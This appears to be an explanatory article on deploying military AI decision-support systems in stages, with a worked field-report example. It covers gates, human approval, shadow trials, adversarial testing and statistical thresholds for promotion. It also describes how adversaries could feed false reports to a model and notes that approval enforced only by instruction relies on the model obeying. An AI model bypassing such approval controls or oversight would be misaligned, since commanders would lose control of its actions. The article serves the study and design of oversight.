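# Staged deployment of AI in defense: shadow, advisory, human-approval and restricted-data operation

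## What are the stages, and why grade an AI system's authority?

Staged deployment means giving an AI system authority in steps. The system first runs alongside the people who do the work without showing them its output. Then they see its output, and after that the system may prepare actions that take effect only when somebody approves them. At each step the organization also limits the data the system can reach. Software companies release new versions in a similar way, and armed forces have a similar but older practice in which a new staff officer drafts orders for a long time before signing any.

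Much of the military AI in question is decision-support software rather than weaponry. It gathers, ranks or interprets information, or proposes options, for a human decision. Project Maven, the best-known American case, began as an effort to detect objects in full-motion video. It went from training algorithms to live use in under a year, according to *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025). Newer systems are often agents, which use software tools to carry out several steps toward a goal. In June 2026 the US Department of Defense announced that it was building a network of agents to support commanders, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story on NDTV. The question of how much authority to give a system is more pressing with agents, because a program that can read a message through a software tool can often send one too.

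### The four modes

| Mode | What the system may read | Who sees its output | What can take effect | What evidence the mode produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Live or replayed inputs, within its data limits | Evaluators, but not the people doing the work | Nothing | Outputs to score against what turned out to be true |
| Advisory | Live inputs, within its data limits | The people doing the work | Nothing by the system's own doing; people may act on what they see | How people decide with the output in front of them |
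| Human-approval | Live inputs and whatever it needs to draft an action, within its data limits | The person with authority to approve, among others | The specific action drafted, once that person approves it | Approvals, refusals and edits, and the results of approved actions |
| Restricted-data | Only what rules and technical controls allow | Depends on the mode it accompanies | Depends on the mode it accompanies | Records of what the system read, kept and sent, and how well it works on that data |

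Before a system enters the next mode, a named authority decides, based on stated evidence, whether it may do so. This decision is called a gate. Promotion moves a system to a mode with more authority, and demotion moves it back.

No official ladder found so far consists of these four modes. Some organizations have published ladders that require evidence before a system moves up, but they divide the stages differently. The scheme here combines practices that developed separately. Running a new system in parallel comes from testing and from software release, where engineers send a copy of real traffic to a new version and discard its answers. Advising a commander and drafting for a commander's signature are ordinary staff work. Kreps uses "shadow" in a nearly opposite sense to shadow mode, for units adopting commercial or open-source AI tools without formal acquisition. The outputs of those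 tools do shape decisions, and the commander may not know the tools exist.

An invented example makes the modes easier to compare. A headquarters receives 400 field reports a day from its units about vehicle breakdowns, sightings, casualties and fuel needs. Duty officers read them and pull out the urgent ones. The headquarters acquires a language-model assistant that reads the same reports.

In shadow mode the assistant marks the reports it would have flagged, and no duty officer sees the marks. In advisory mode a flag appears beside the report on the officer's screen, and the officer decides what to do. In human-approval mode the assistant also drafts a request, such as for a medical evacuation or a drone to look at a stretch of road, with the address and details filled in. The request is not sent until an officer with the right authority approves it.

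To score the assistant, evaluators need ground truth, the best available later finding of what the correct answer was. Suppose they conclude that 20 of the day's 400 reports were urgent. The assistant flagged 30, and 16 of those were among the 20. It therefore had 4 misses (urgent reports it did not flag) and 14 false alarms (flags on reports that were not urgent). It was right about 382 of the 400 reports, or 95.5%, but an assistant that flagged nothing would have been right about 380. Evaluators have to count misses and false alarms separately because a miss can delay an evacuation, while a false alarm takes up an officer's attention. Ground truth is also often uncertain, since a report that nobody followed up may have been harmless or may have been a warning.

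### Authority and data access are separate scales

Restricted-data operation appears in the same table as the other modes, but it limits what data a system can access, while the others set how much authority it has. The field-report assistant could run in shadow mode with access to every classified message in the headquarters and still be unable to change anything. It could also draft fuel requests for approval from an unclassified stock list, which would give it more authority but far less information to leak. A good record on one scale therefore doesn't justify moving the system up the other.

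In practice, an assistant tends to need more data as it gains authority. It may need only the text of a casualty report to flag it as urgent, but it needs the unit's position, and perhaps the aircraft's, to draft the evacuation request. Someone who approves the assistant's move to the next stage can therefore end up approving wider data access without having considered it.

In ordinary use, "restricted data" can mean two nearly opposite arrangements. An organization may limit the system to less sensitive material, such as training reports or unclassified logistics, so that a leak would do little damage. Or it may give the system access to classified data under controls, for example on a closed network that logs every document the system opens. An assistant's good performance on unclassified logistics messages is weak evidence of how well it will read intelligence reports, which use different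 vocabulary and leave out different information.

When capitalized, "Restricted Data" is a US legal category defined in the Atomic Energy Act. It covers information on the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons and on the production and use of special nuclear material. Permission to run an AI system on "restricted data" in the everyday sense does not give it access to that information.

### Levels of automation

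The idea of grading a machine's authority comes from research on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate remote vehicles and mechanical arms on the seabed. Divers were reaching their depth limits and no robot could do the job alone, so the practical course was to let a computer do part of the work under supervision. In their MIT laboratory, an operator could record a series of commands for an arm (take the nut off the bolt, put it in the box), start the sequence, watch, and take back control by pulling on the stick.

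This work produced a list of ten levels, which most people now cite in the form given by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 upward it acts on its own. It always informs the human afterward at level 7, does so only on request at level 8, and decides whether to do so at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the human.

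Advisory mode covers levels 2 to 4, and human-approval mode is level 5. The step from level 5 to level 6 deserves the most attention, because at level 6 the system treats no response as approval. If the duty officer is asleep or busy, a request is held at level 5 but goes out at level 6. None of the modes in the table reaches level 6. Shadow mode does not fit the scale well. It is level 1 for the duty officer, who gets no help from the computer, even though the computer is working on every case.

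Parasuraman and his colleagues also argued that a single number is too coarse to describe a system's level of automation. They split a task into four functions (acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and let each have its own level. In advisory mode, the field-report assistant is highly automated in analysis but not at all in execution. Air Force experimenters now divide tasks in a similar way, but more finely. Their model of command and control, described in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, maps more than 50 decision points to work out which a machine could take on or support.

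Researchers dispute how much the levels can predict. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published descriptions more seriously than he expected. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the existing data on human performance can support design decisions in complex workplaces, and they question why designers stay attached to a model of doubtful predictive value. Their doubt seems to me to apply to staged deployment too, though it is less damaging there than it might appear, because a level is still a good label for what a machine is allowed to do. How well a duty officer will work with a machine at that level has to be measured separately.

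### "In" the loop and "on" the loop

Military documents seldom use the ten levels. Instead, they use phrases such as a human "in" or "on" the loop, whose meanings vary. For US weapons, the reference point is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets out the directive's categories. With a human in the loop, a weapon engages only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. With a human on the loop, the weapon can select and engage targets by itself while an operator monitors it and can halt it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon needs no further intervention once someone has activated it.

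Air Force officers who test AI aids for battle managers define "in the loop" and "on the loop" differently from the weapons directive. Colonel John Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that a human in the loop helps build the decision, whereas with a human on the loop, the computer does all the recommending, triaging and sequencing and the person makes "some final decisions". An Air Force human on the loop therefore still decides before anything happens, which corresponds to advisory or human-approval mode. Under the weapons directive, a human on the loop may only be able to stop what the machine has begun, which gives the machine more authority than any mode in the table.

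A revision of US targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026 but not publicly released, uses "human in the loop" in another sense. According to NDTV, the document applies the phrase to current practice because a human initiates actions, and it foresees systems in which AI initiates them under human monitoring. A Department of Defense official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements could be true of the same system if the document and the official mean different things by the phrase.

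American policy does not require a human in the loop for weapons either. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Congressional Research Service (2026) points out in an April note does not mean a human in the loop. The directive also covers only weapons, so it would not apply to the field-report assistant, even if the assistant's flags led, some steps later, to a strike. The White House ordered a review of the directive in mid-2026, so its wording may change.

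*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) argues that having a "human in the loop" is not a sufficient safeguard. It says the system's design must also keep outputs open to challenge and prevent them from triggering action directly. The paper places authorization in a separate layer that the state controls and the model cannot bypass. The proposal is conceptual, with no experimental evidence, and it withholds the internal mechanisms as trade secrets. It still gives a usable test for human-approval mode, which is whether the model can act without approval. If the field-report assistant holds the credentials to send an evacuation request and is only instructed to wait, approval depends on the model following that instruction. The system enforces approval when only the officer's account can send the request.

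### The argument for going in steps

An organization can give an AI system less authority than the system is capable of using, and can keep that limit in place for as long as it likes. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. An operator still makes the final call on each engagement, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive.

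The reason to grade an AI system's authority is that each mode limits the harm from errors while producing evidence for the next. If the assistant misses a casualty report in shadow mode, the duty officer still reads the report, and evaluators record the miss. With enough of these records, they can estimate how often the assistant misses reports, and which kinds. In advisory mode, errors can affect decisions, but a person still decides whether to follow the advice. The headquarters can then learn whether officers catch the errors or show automation bias, following the machine despite evidence that should have stopped them, which shadow mode could not reveal. Human-approval mode then shows which drafts officers refuse or correct, before anyone considers letting requests go out unread.

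Laboratory testing alone cannot replace staged deployment. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, warns in its study of AI decision support that such systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data, and that data about combat is scarce. An assistant trained on tidy exercise reports may misread a tired radio operator's abbreviations. Testing it on that operator's reports, preferably before anybody relies on it, would show whether it does. CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which a system may operate, and that units using it be certified regularly, so permission to use it would be limited to particular settings and could lapse.

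The argument rests on a weak assumption, that evidence from one mode carries over to the next. Parasuraman and colleagues observed that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it. Officers who know that a machine is flagging urgent reports may read the unflagged ones less closely, and a miss that was harmless in shadow mode can then do serious harm. Four misses in 400 reports is therefore a finding about the assistant alone, and does not yet show how well the headquarters performs when using it. Evidence may also fail to carry over from one setting to another. Kreps cautions that results from exercises may overstate readiness when the exercise lacks the stress and unpredictability of a real adversary.

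Waiting also has drawbacks. If duty officers miss six urgent reports a day and the assistant would have caught five of them, each extra week in shadow mode leaves 35 urgent reports unnoticed. Kreps recalls that early laser-guided bombs spent years in limited trials or niche roles although they were technically viable. Slow official channels can also push units toward unvetted tools, so she recommends fielding secure, approved ones for common tasks.

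She also suggests grading authority case by case. A high-confidence identification could authorize immediate action, a medium one would go to human review, and a low one would require more collection. With the field reports, the assistant could send some requests unread while others waited for an officer. This would save time where time matters most, but it depends on the confidence score being reliable, and a system can assign high confidence to a wrong answer on the kinds of reports its training data lacked. According to Kreps, NATO officials at Naval Air Station Sigonella acknowledged that member states apply different thresholds, so the same score could release a request in one headquarters and hold it in another.

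## How does shadow operation work, and what can it not show?

How much evaluators can learn from a shadow run depends on how they set it up.

### Setting up a run

Suppose the headquarters with 400 field reports a day wants to try its assistant. Engineers copy each report to the assistant as it arrives, with its abbreviations and typing errors intact, because tidying the reports would make the test easier than the real job. The assistant must also have access only to information that was available to the duty officers at that moment. If it opens a casualty file an hour late, after someone has added "evacuated 14:20", it may flag the report correctly only because of that note.

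The engineers then remove every write and send permission from the assistant's account, so it cannot send a message, edit a record or start a task. But even read-only queries written by AI can expose sensitive fields, run up costs and hurt performance, as De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun (2026) point out in *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations*. For example, the assistant's searches could slow down the database that the duty officers use, which would change the work that the shadow run is meant to observe.

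The officers must not see the AI's output by any route, because it will be compared with their decisions. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, which lays out stages for hospital AI, keeps the output out of both clinical decisions and the medical record. A headquarters would have to keep it out of the watch log, which the next shift reads.

Each answer also needs a time stamp from before the outcome was known. A children's hospital did this in *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*. Over six months in 2024, a model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions as each patient was admitted. The hospital stored the predictions where clinicians could not see them, and researchers later scored them against the actual stays. The field-report assistant's log should also record which version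 of the model gave each answer, because if engineers update the model halfway through, they have tested two systems. The number of reports they need for each version depends largely on how rare urgent reports are.

Finally, evaluators compare the answers with the officers' decisions and with ground truth. They need ground truth because an assistant that had learned the officers' habits perfectly would agree with them on every report and miss every urgent one they miss. Ground truth often takes work to establish. For tissue samples on which pathologists disagree, *High Time for Pathology AI* suggests a consensus of experts, further laboratory tests, or the patient's later outcome. Rough military counterparts are a panel of experienced officers, drone imagery, and what happened on the road that afternoon. Whoever sets the ground truth should not see the assistant's answers. In *Critical Care–Specific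 vs General-Purpose Large Language Models*, three intensive care doctors settled the correct diagnoses without seeing the models' answers.

### Judging disagreements blind

Sometimes the officer and the assistant disagree and no later event shows which was right. A reviewer then has to decide, and a reviewer who knows which answer came from the machine may be swayed by their opinion of machines in general.

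*Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* describes a way around this. Ten clinicians each reviewed 80 patient visits. For each visit, they received one list of diagnoses and orders, either from one of two models or from the record of what clinicians had decided, without being told which. They marked the items they disagreed with and added any that were missing, so the count covered both kinds of error. With field reports, the evaluators would also have to put the model's and the duty officer's answers into the same format, because the officer's shorthand would reveal the source.

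*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* had the same physicians rate answers with and without blinding, but they saw different clinical questions in the two stages. A difference in their ratings could come from the questions or the blinding, so comparing the stages does not show how much the blinding matters.

Reviewing only the disagreements is also a mistake. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) compared a small language model with the larger one whose decisions it had learned to imitate, on the task of choosing which home-care workers to contact. The models disagreed on 77 of 880 recorded cases. A professional scheduler judged all 77 blind and sided with the small model 48 times and the large one 29 times. The margin is modest (the 95% interval for the small model's share is 51% to 72%) and rests on one person's judgment.

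The scheduler also judged 115 cases on which the models agreed. The researchers weighted these to represent the full set, so each of the 66 joint approvals in the sample represented between eight and nine cases. By the scheduler's standard, the small model had a false-approval rate of 27.3%, compared with 19.9% for the large model, and a false-rejection rate of 2.4%, compared with 9.8%. Scoring the small model against the large model's answers had not revealed the extra false approvals. Similarly, a field report that both the officer and the assistant overlook produces no disagreement, so reviewers will find it only if they read a sample of the reports on which the two agreed.

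### Replay, live running and "shadow pilots"

Evaluators can feed a shadow system old data, which is called replay, or live data. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) distinguishes replay and passive shadow running from active live testing, in which the system's choices take effect. With replay, evaluators can run last year's 146,000 reports overnight, repeat the run after every software change, and score it immediately because they already know many of the outcomes. But the archive may lack garbled or duplicate reports, and the model may have been trained on parts of it.

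Shadow operation catches some faults that replay and laboratory tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades to the software components of embodied agents, which act through a body such as a robot's. Of the faults detected before activation, tests in an isolated environment found 60% and shadow operation found the other 40%. One kind of fault, instability when a component retried a failed operation, appeared only under live timing. These percentages come from an experiment run by the procedure's designers, so they could be quite different for another system.

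Some "shadow pilots" are already in advisory mode. De La Cruz and her colleagues propose a "shadow-mode pilot" for security operations centers, where analysts look for intrusions in computer networks. The pilot has limited read-only access and no automated response, but its evidence includes how useful the analysts found the system, which they can't judge without seeing its output. Such a pilot may be sensible, but an organization that counts it as shadow operation skips the period in which it could have measured how well its people do unaided.

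### Riddick's proposal and the defense record

In September 2022 Jaret Riddick, then the Pentagon's principal director for autonomy, suggested borrowing shadow mode from Tesla. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon may take a page out of Tesla's playbook*, he described a car in which one AI drives while another runs in the background for development. Critics had told him that constant monitoring would slow autonomy down, and he replied that companies were already doing it.

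Besides the silent development system, Riddick's proposal included separate AIs in the same machine "to control trusted behavior of the autonomy". These would not be in shadow mode, because an AI that controls behavior has authority over the machine.

He was leading Operational Trust in Mission Autonomy (OPTIMA), a program to make trust something engineers could measure. He said to the same audience that neuroscientists had told him this was impossible. The program was then in an "exploration phase", with standards to follow.

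The publications that followed are mostly about measuring trust. *Using Human Machine Teaming to Accelerate Operational Trust in Mission Autonomy* (2023), a set of slides from the Aerospace Corporation, proposed that users train with a system from the start so that trust grows along with the system's autonomy. *Designing for Trust* (Rigsbee, Basantis and colleagues, 2023) offered a method for identifying metrics of operational trust. A related center that the Pentagon established in 2023 produced the *CaTE Guidebook for TEVV of LAWS* (April 2025), a guide to developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons. None of these appears to report a shadow run, and no public result from one under OPTIMA has been found.

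The Department of Defense has since issued official guidance for testers. Its *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) calls for testing calibrated trust and human-machine teaming during development, and a companion guidebook on autonomous systems calls for iterative evaluation as capabilities grow. Both are instructions, so numerical evidence has to come from experiments.

The closest public comparison between military staff and machines is a series of Air Force experiments called DASH. These were not shadow runs, although the unit that hosts them is also known as the Shadow Operations Center-Nellis (Henley, 2026, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*). In the second experiment, according to the U.S. Air Force, software developed for two weeks was about as accurate as people, and one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

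In the third experiment, evaluators found 97% of the best AI tool's plans viable and tactically valid, against 48% of the human plans, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, gave several caveats. The organizers had deliberately taken the participants outside their normal training and given them an hour. The data were unclassified approximations of what planners normally use. The company behind the best tool had also reformatted the whole briefing package so that its software could process it.

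The 97% is also the best result among tools from six companies, while the 48% appears to cover the human plans generally. Breaking Defense does not report whether the evaluators knew which plans came from machines. Because the problems were hypothetical, no later event could show whether a "viable" plan would have worked. The experiment is evidence that software can draft plans quickly under those conditions. It did not test the tools in a working headquarters, as a shadow run would, and Ohlund said none of them was ready for operational use.

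### What hospitals have learned

Medicine has published far more on shadow operation than defense has, so most of the numbers have to come from there. Hospitals call the method a silent trial. In *Artificial intelligence in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) attribute its value to the lack of evidence on how a medical AI product performs in the place that will use it.

*The silent trial* (2022) shows how large the gap between performance in development and in shadow operation can be. A model built to predict obstruction in infants with swollen kidneys had an AUC of 0.90 in development but 0.50 when it ran silently on new patients. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

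When the researchers looked for the cause, they found that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney was obstructed, and that the image format had changed. After corrections, the model reached 0.85 to 0.91 on two independent silent datasets. Clinicians relying on the first version would have been using uninformative predictions. A headquarters could have the same problem if a radio software update changes the layout of reports or a new brigade uses its own abbreviations.

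I would be cautious about carrying more than that over to defense. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of the research, finds that silent evaluation still has no standard method, so even hospitals can't easily compare their results. Unlike a headquarters, a hospital usually learns the actual outcome, such as how long a child stayed, and does not have to deal with people trying to fool the model.

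### Outcomes that nobody learns

Suppose, as before, that 20 of the day's 400 reports are urgent. The duty officers catch 14 and miss six. The assistant flags 30 reports, including 11 of the 14 the officers caught and five of the six they missed. Now suppose the headquarters follows up only the reports its officers flagged, and the evaluators treat the rest as not urgent.

| | True count | Count from followed-up reports only |
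|---|---|---|
| Urgent reports | 20 | 14 |
| Urgent reports the assistant flagged | 16 | 11 |
| Assistant's misses | 4 | 3 |
| Assistant's false alarms | 14 | 19 |
| Officers' misses | 6 | 0 |

The assistant's five most valuable flags are counted as false alarms, and the officers appear never to miss anything. More data will not correct this, because each additional day of data has the same bias. To correct it, the headquarters has to follow up some reports that its officers did not flag, including a few that the assistant did not flag either. That takes patrols and drone hours, which is presumably why it didn't follow them up before.

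Officers' decisions can also prevent the outcome that would have tested a warning. If the assistant marks a road as dangerous and the officers, for reasons of their own, send the convoy another way, no ambush takes place and the warning looks wrong. *AI as an intervention* recommends causal off-policy evaluation alongside silent trials. These statistical methods use records of past decisions to estimate what would have happened under a different way of deciding. They need past cases in which people made the choice that the system proposes. If no officer ever sent a convoy down a road like that one, the records contain little to estimate from.

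Withholding output also raises an ethical problem. *Transforming sepsis management* observes that silent deployment complicates informed consent, because a model may produce a warning that could help a patient but that clinicians never see. A soldier whose casualty report goes unread is in a similar position. Evaluators who watch the assistant's flags live need a rule, agreed in advance, for when to alert an officer. They should record each alert and exclude that case from the comparison, since the officer no longer decided alone.

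### People and adversaries do not react to hidden output

Shadow operation can measure an AI system's accuracy on new cases, its speed, and its compatibility with incoming data, according to *High Time for Pathology AI*, but it cannot directly establish whether the system saves pathologists work or reporting time. Nor can it directly establish such savings for duty officers, because their reaction to the system's flags is unknown until they see them.

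During shadow operation, the system's flags change nothing, so an enemy has no reason to respond to them. Once drones are sent to particular roads because of the flags, an enemy may notice which radio messages attract a drone and transmit false ones. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a shadow stage that runs an agent on real inputs with its side effects blocked, and a separate stage in which testers play adaptive attackers.

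The orthopaedic guide also requires tests with difficult inputs, such as scans distorted by metal implants, before a system leaves the silent stage. Those tests are useful, but they do not cover an adversary who studies the model and adapts. For that, a headquarters would need testers who can see how the assistant responds and change their false reports accordingly.

### Why an agent is harder to shadow

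The difficulty is greater with an agent, because each action changes what the agent sees next. Suppose the assistant can now respond to a sighting of vehicles near a bridge by searching earlier reports, requesting a drone, studying the pictures and drafting a warning to nearby units. In shadow mode it can search the reports, because reading them doesn't change the situation, but it cannot request the drone. If the duty officer radios a patrol instead, the pictures are never taken, and nobody learns how the assistant would have interpreted them. Shadow operation therefore tests everything the agent does up to the first action with consequences, but very little after that.

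To continue the test, evaluators might give the assistant a false confirmation and some invented pictures, but then they are testing it in a scenario they wrote. They might instead update it after each of the officer's actions and ask what it would do next. This gives them many steps to score, but each one starts from a situation the officer created.

Suppose the assistant chooses correctly 95% of the time in those situations. If its errors were independent, it would get ten steps in a row right only about 60% of the time. Ten steps is a realistic number, since *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that 68% of the agents in use run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. The real figure could be higher if the assistant notices and repairs its mistakes, or much lower if one bad request leads it into situations it handles badly, and the officers'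 records cannot show which.

Of the researchers covered here, those working on self-driving cars have studied this problem most closely. They distinguish open-loop tests, which score a planner on recorded drives, from closed-loop tests, in which the planner drives and its actions affect what happens next. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that an open-loop test measures performance only in situations that the expert driver got into. Tesla's shadow mode has the same limit, because the background software never has to recover from its own steering.

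How much this matters in practice depends on the score. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports that the traditional measures, which record how far the planned path strays from the expert's, have no reliable correlation with closed-loop performance. A newer score that includes collisions, staying on the drivable area and progress ranked planners in nearly the same order as the closed-loop test, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be identical. This is encouraging for shadow operation and suggests that evaluators should score dangerous errors rather than differences from the human. But the comparison covers only eight planners, and the paper suggests that small deviations may "snowball" into failures that the open-loop score does not catch.

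A sandbox, a simulated copy of the systems an agent works with, lets evaluators see the later steps and check the final state. *Voice Agents* (2026) argues that evaluators should always check that state rather than rely on an agent's claim that an action succeeded. In a set of 278 simulated customer-service tasks that the paper cites, voice agents left the database in the required state 31% to 51% of the time under clean conditions and 26% to 38% under realistic ones.

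However, engineers usually build the sandbox from records of past requests, and it has to respond correctly to requests that nobody has made before. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) warns that a model can predict likely futures well under the behavior it learned from and still be wrong about the effects of other actions. For example, a simulated drone unit may accept every request because the real unit did, but the real unit was receiving only three requests a day, from officers who knew it was short of aircraft. If the assistant sent 30 a day, the real unit might start turning down urgent requests, and neither the shadow log nor the sandbox would have shown this risk.

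## How much evidence is enough to let a system advise?

In advisory mode, the assistant's flags influence duty officers, so whoever decides whether to allow it needs to know how much a shadow record can prove. On the day described earlier, the assistant missed 4 of 20 urgent reports. Suppose its developers find and fix the causes, and the new version then completes a shadow run in which it misses none.

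### What a clean record proves

Let p be the assistant's true miss rate, the share of urgent reports it would fail to flag over a very long run. It catches any one urgent report with probability 1 − p. If the reports are independent, so that a miss on one makes a miss on another neither more nor less likely, it catches n in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A poor assistant could do that by luck, but the luck becomes less likely as n grows. To find the highest miss rate that is still plausible, set the probability of a clean run to 5% and solve for p:

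(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This value of p is the 95% upper bound. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the 3/n rule to surgeons, some of whom claimed no complications in their series of keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without complications can rule out a complication rate much above 3%, but not a rate of 2%.

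The table shows how many urgent reports the assistant needs for three claims. The last column comes from the same calculation with one miss allowed.

| Claim about the miss rate | Urgent reports needed with no misses | Urgent reports needed with one miss allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The 95% is how reliably the test catches an assistant that misses too many urgent reports. An assistant with a miss rate of exactly 1% would still get through 299 urgent reports without missing any about one time in 20, so an organization that tests many systems this way will promote some that it should have held back.

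A no-miss rule also rejects some good systems. An assistant that misses only one urgent report in 1,000 has a 26% chance of missing at least one in a test of 299, and so failing. If the headquarters instead uses 473 urgent reports and allows one miss, the same assistant fails only 8% of the time, but the test requires 174 more urgent reports.

### Rare reports and separate conditions

Only urgent reports count toward the bound on misses, and most reports are routine. At the headquarters in the example, 5% of the 400 daily reports are urgent, so 299 urgent ones arrive in about 15 days. At a headquarters with the same daily volume but only 2% urgent, evaluators need about 14,950 reports to get 299 urgent ones, and collecting them takes 37 days. To support a claim that the miss rate there is below 0.1%, they would have to run the assistant in shadow mode for more than a year.

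The quieter headquarters may also want the assistant to pass separately in four conditions, such as routine traffic, night operations, heavy fighting and radio interference. It then needs 299 urgent reports in each condition, which means collecting 59,800 reports in all, urgent and non-urgent. That takes 150 days if the reports divide evenly among the conditions, but they probably won't. If interference affects one report in 20, collecting the 299 urgent reports for that condition takes about two years.

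Testing the conditions together would be quicker, but it can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the assistant misses 2% of urgent reports in ordinary conditions and 30% under interference, and a tenth of urgent reports arrive under interference. Its overall miss rate is 4.8%, so it would meet a 5% limit despite the 30% miss rate under interference, when officers may need the most help.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that test cases must represent all important inputs in proportion to how often they occur in use. This gives a representative average but includes very few rare cases. If interference is rare, a headquarters can add cases of it from its archive or from exercises, assess the system's performance on them separately, and weight them by how often interference occurs in use when it calculates the average.

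Each added condition also makes it harder for a good assistant to pass. An assistant that misses one urgent report in 1,000 has a 74% chance of a clean run in one condition, but a 30% chance of clean runs in all four. A headquarters that demands four clean runs should expect to reject most systems of that quality. The alternative is to allow a few misses and collect more reports.

Someone has to choose which conditions to test. *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (O'Brien, 2025) surveys factors that affect language-model systems in defense use, including typing errors, jargon, deadlines, contradictory or obsolete documents, and questions whose correct answer is "I don't know". O'Brien warns that testing every combination of even a short list of factors soon becomes infeasible. Ten factors with two settings each make 1,024 combinations, and testing each combination with 299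 urgent reports would require more than 306,000 reports.

An assistant can also fail under conditions between the ones evaluators test. The Department of Defense tells its testers that a small change in input can sharply change a machine-learning model's output, so ordinary experimental designs tend to overestimate how predictable the system is. It recommends measuring worst-case performance separately, by having testers search for failures and use each result to choose the next input. Evaluators should leave those results out of the bound on the failure rate, because cases chosen for their difficulty are weak evidence of how often the assistant fails in normal use.

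### Misses, false alarms and the average

An assistant that flagged every report would never miss an urgent one and would be useless. Evaluators therefore need a limit on false alarms too, and a single score for both kinds of error can mislead them. Here is the assistant's first version beside an invented rival, on the same 400 reports:

| | Assistant | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Reports flagged | 30 | 18 |
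| Urgent reports flagged, of 20 | 16 | 12 |
| Misses | 4 | 8 |
| False alarms | 14 | 6 |
| Accuracy | 95.5% | 96.5% |
| F1 score | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The rival is more accurate overall but misses twice as many urgent reports. The two systems have almost the same F1 score, a common measure that gives equal weight to recall (the share of urgent reports that the system flags) and precision (the share of flags that are right). The Department of Defense cautions that on most real missions, decision makers would prefer one model over another with the same F1 score, and that some levels of precision or recall are unacceptable.

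A headquarters can state its preference as the number of false alarms, c, that it would accept to avoid one miss. The assistant's errors are then equivalent to 4c + 14 false alarms and the rival's to 8c + 6, so the assistant is better whenever c is greater than 2. Almost any officer would set c much higher than that for casualty reports, but for fuel requests the choice between the two systems could be close.

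Some misses are also more serious than others. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary agent that reassigns two units. One is a maintenance unit moving between support areas, and the other is screening the main attack an hour before it begins. A test plan that treats both as "unit reassignments" might sample only the harmless one. Likewise, a headquarters may need a separate limit on misses for the few reports where one could lead to a death.

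### Comparing the assistant with the officers

The officers missed 6 of the 20 urgent reports that day, so a 1% limit would hold the assistant to a far higher standard than the people it is meant to help. It would be fairer to score both on the same reports. If evaluators took the officers' miss rate from a calm month and the assistant's from a week of heavy fighting, any difference would partly reflect the change in conditions.

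| | Officers caught it | Officers missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant caught it | 11 | 5 |
| Assistant missed it | 3 | 1 |

The officers and the assistant had the same result on 12 of these reports, so only the other eight help to show which is better. The assistant did better on five of them. If the two were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the assistant would do better on at least five of eight 36% of the time, so one day proves very little. If the same pattern held for ten days, the assistant would do better on 50 reports and worse on 30, and a lead at least that large would happen by chance a little under 2% of the time. So 200 urgent reports could show that the assistant misses fewer than the officers do, but they could not show a miss rate below 1%, even if the assistant missed none.

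Evaluators should make the same comparison on the routine reports. An assistant that flagged everything would be right whenever it disagreed with an officer about an urgent report, but wrong in nearly every other disagreement. Evaluators could require that the assistant miss fewer urgent reports than the officers do and raise, for example, no more than 15 false alarms a day.

The assistant could also do worse than the officers and still be useful as an adviser, if it catches reports that they tend to miss. On this day, the officers and the assistant caught 19 of the 20 between them. Advisory mode could have caught at most that many, and only if officers had acted on every correct flag and read the unflagged reports as carefully as before.

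### Fixing the threshold before the run

Before testing, evaluators need to write down which version of the system they will test, in which conditions, and on how many urgent reports. They also need to specify how many misses and false alarms they will allow, and how they will treat reports whose ground truth remains in dispute. Otherwise, after seeing the results, they could find a reason to drop an inconvenient condition, reclassify a miss as a doubtful case, or raise the limit on false alarms.

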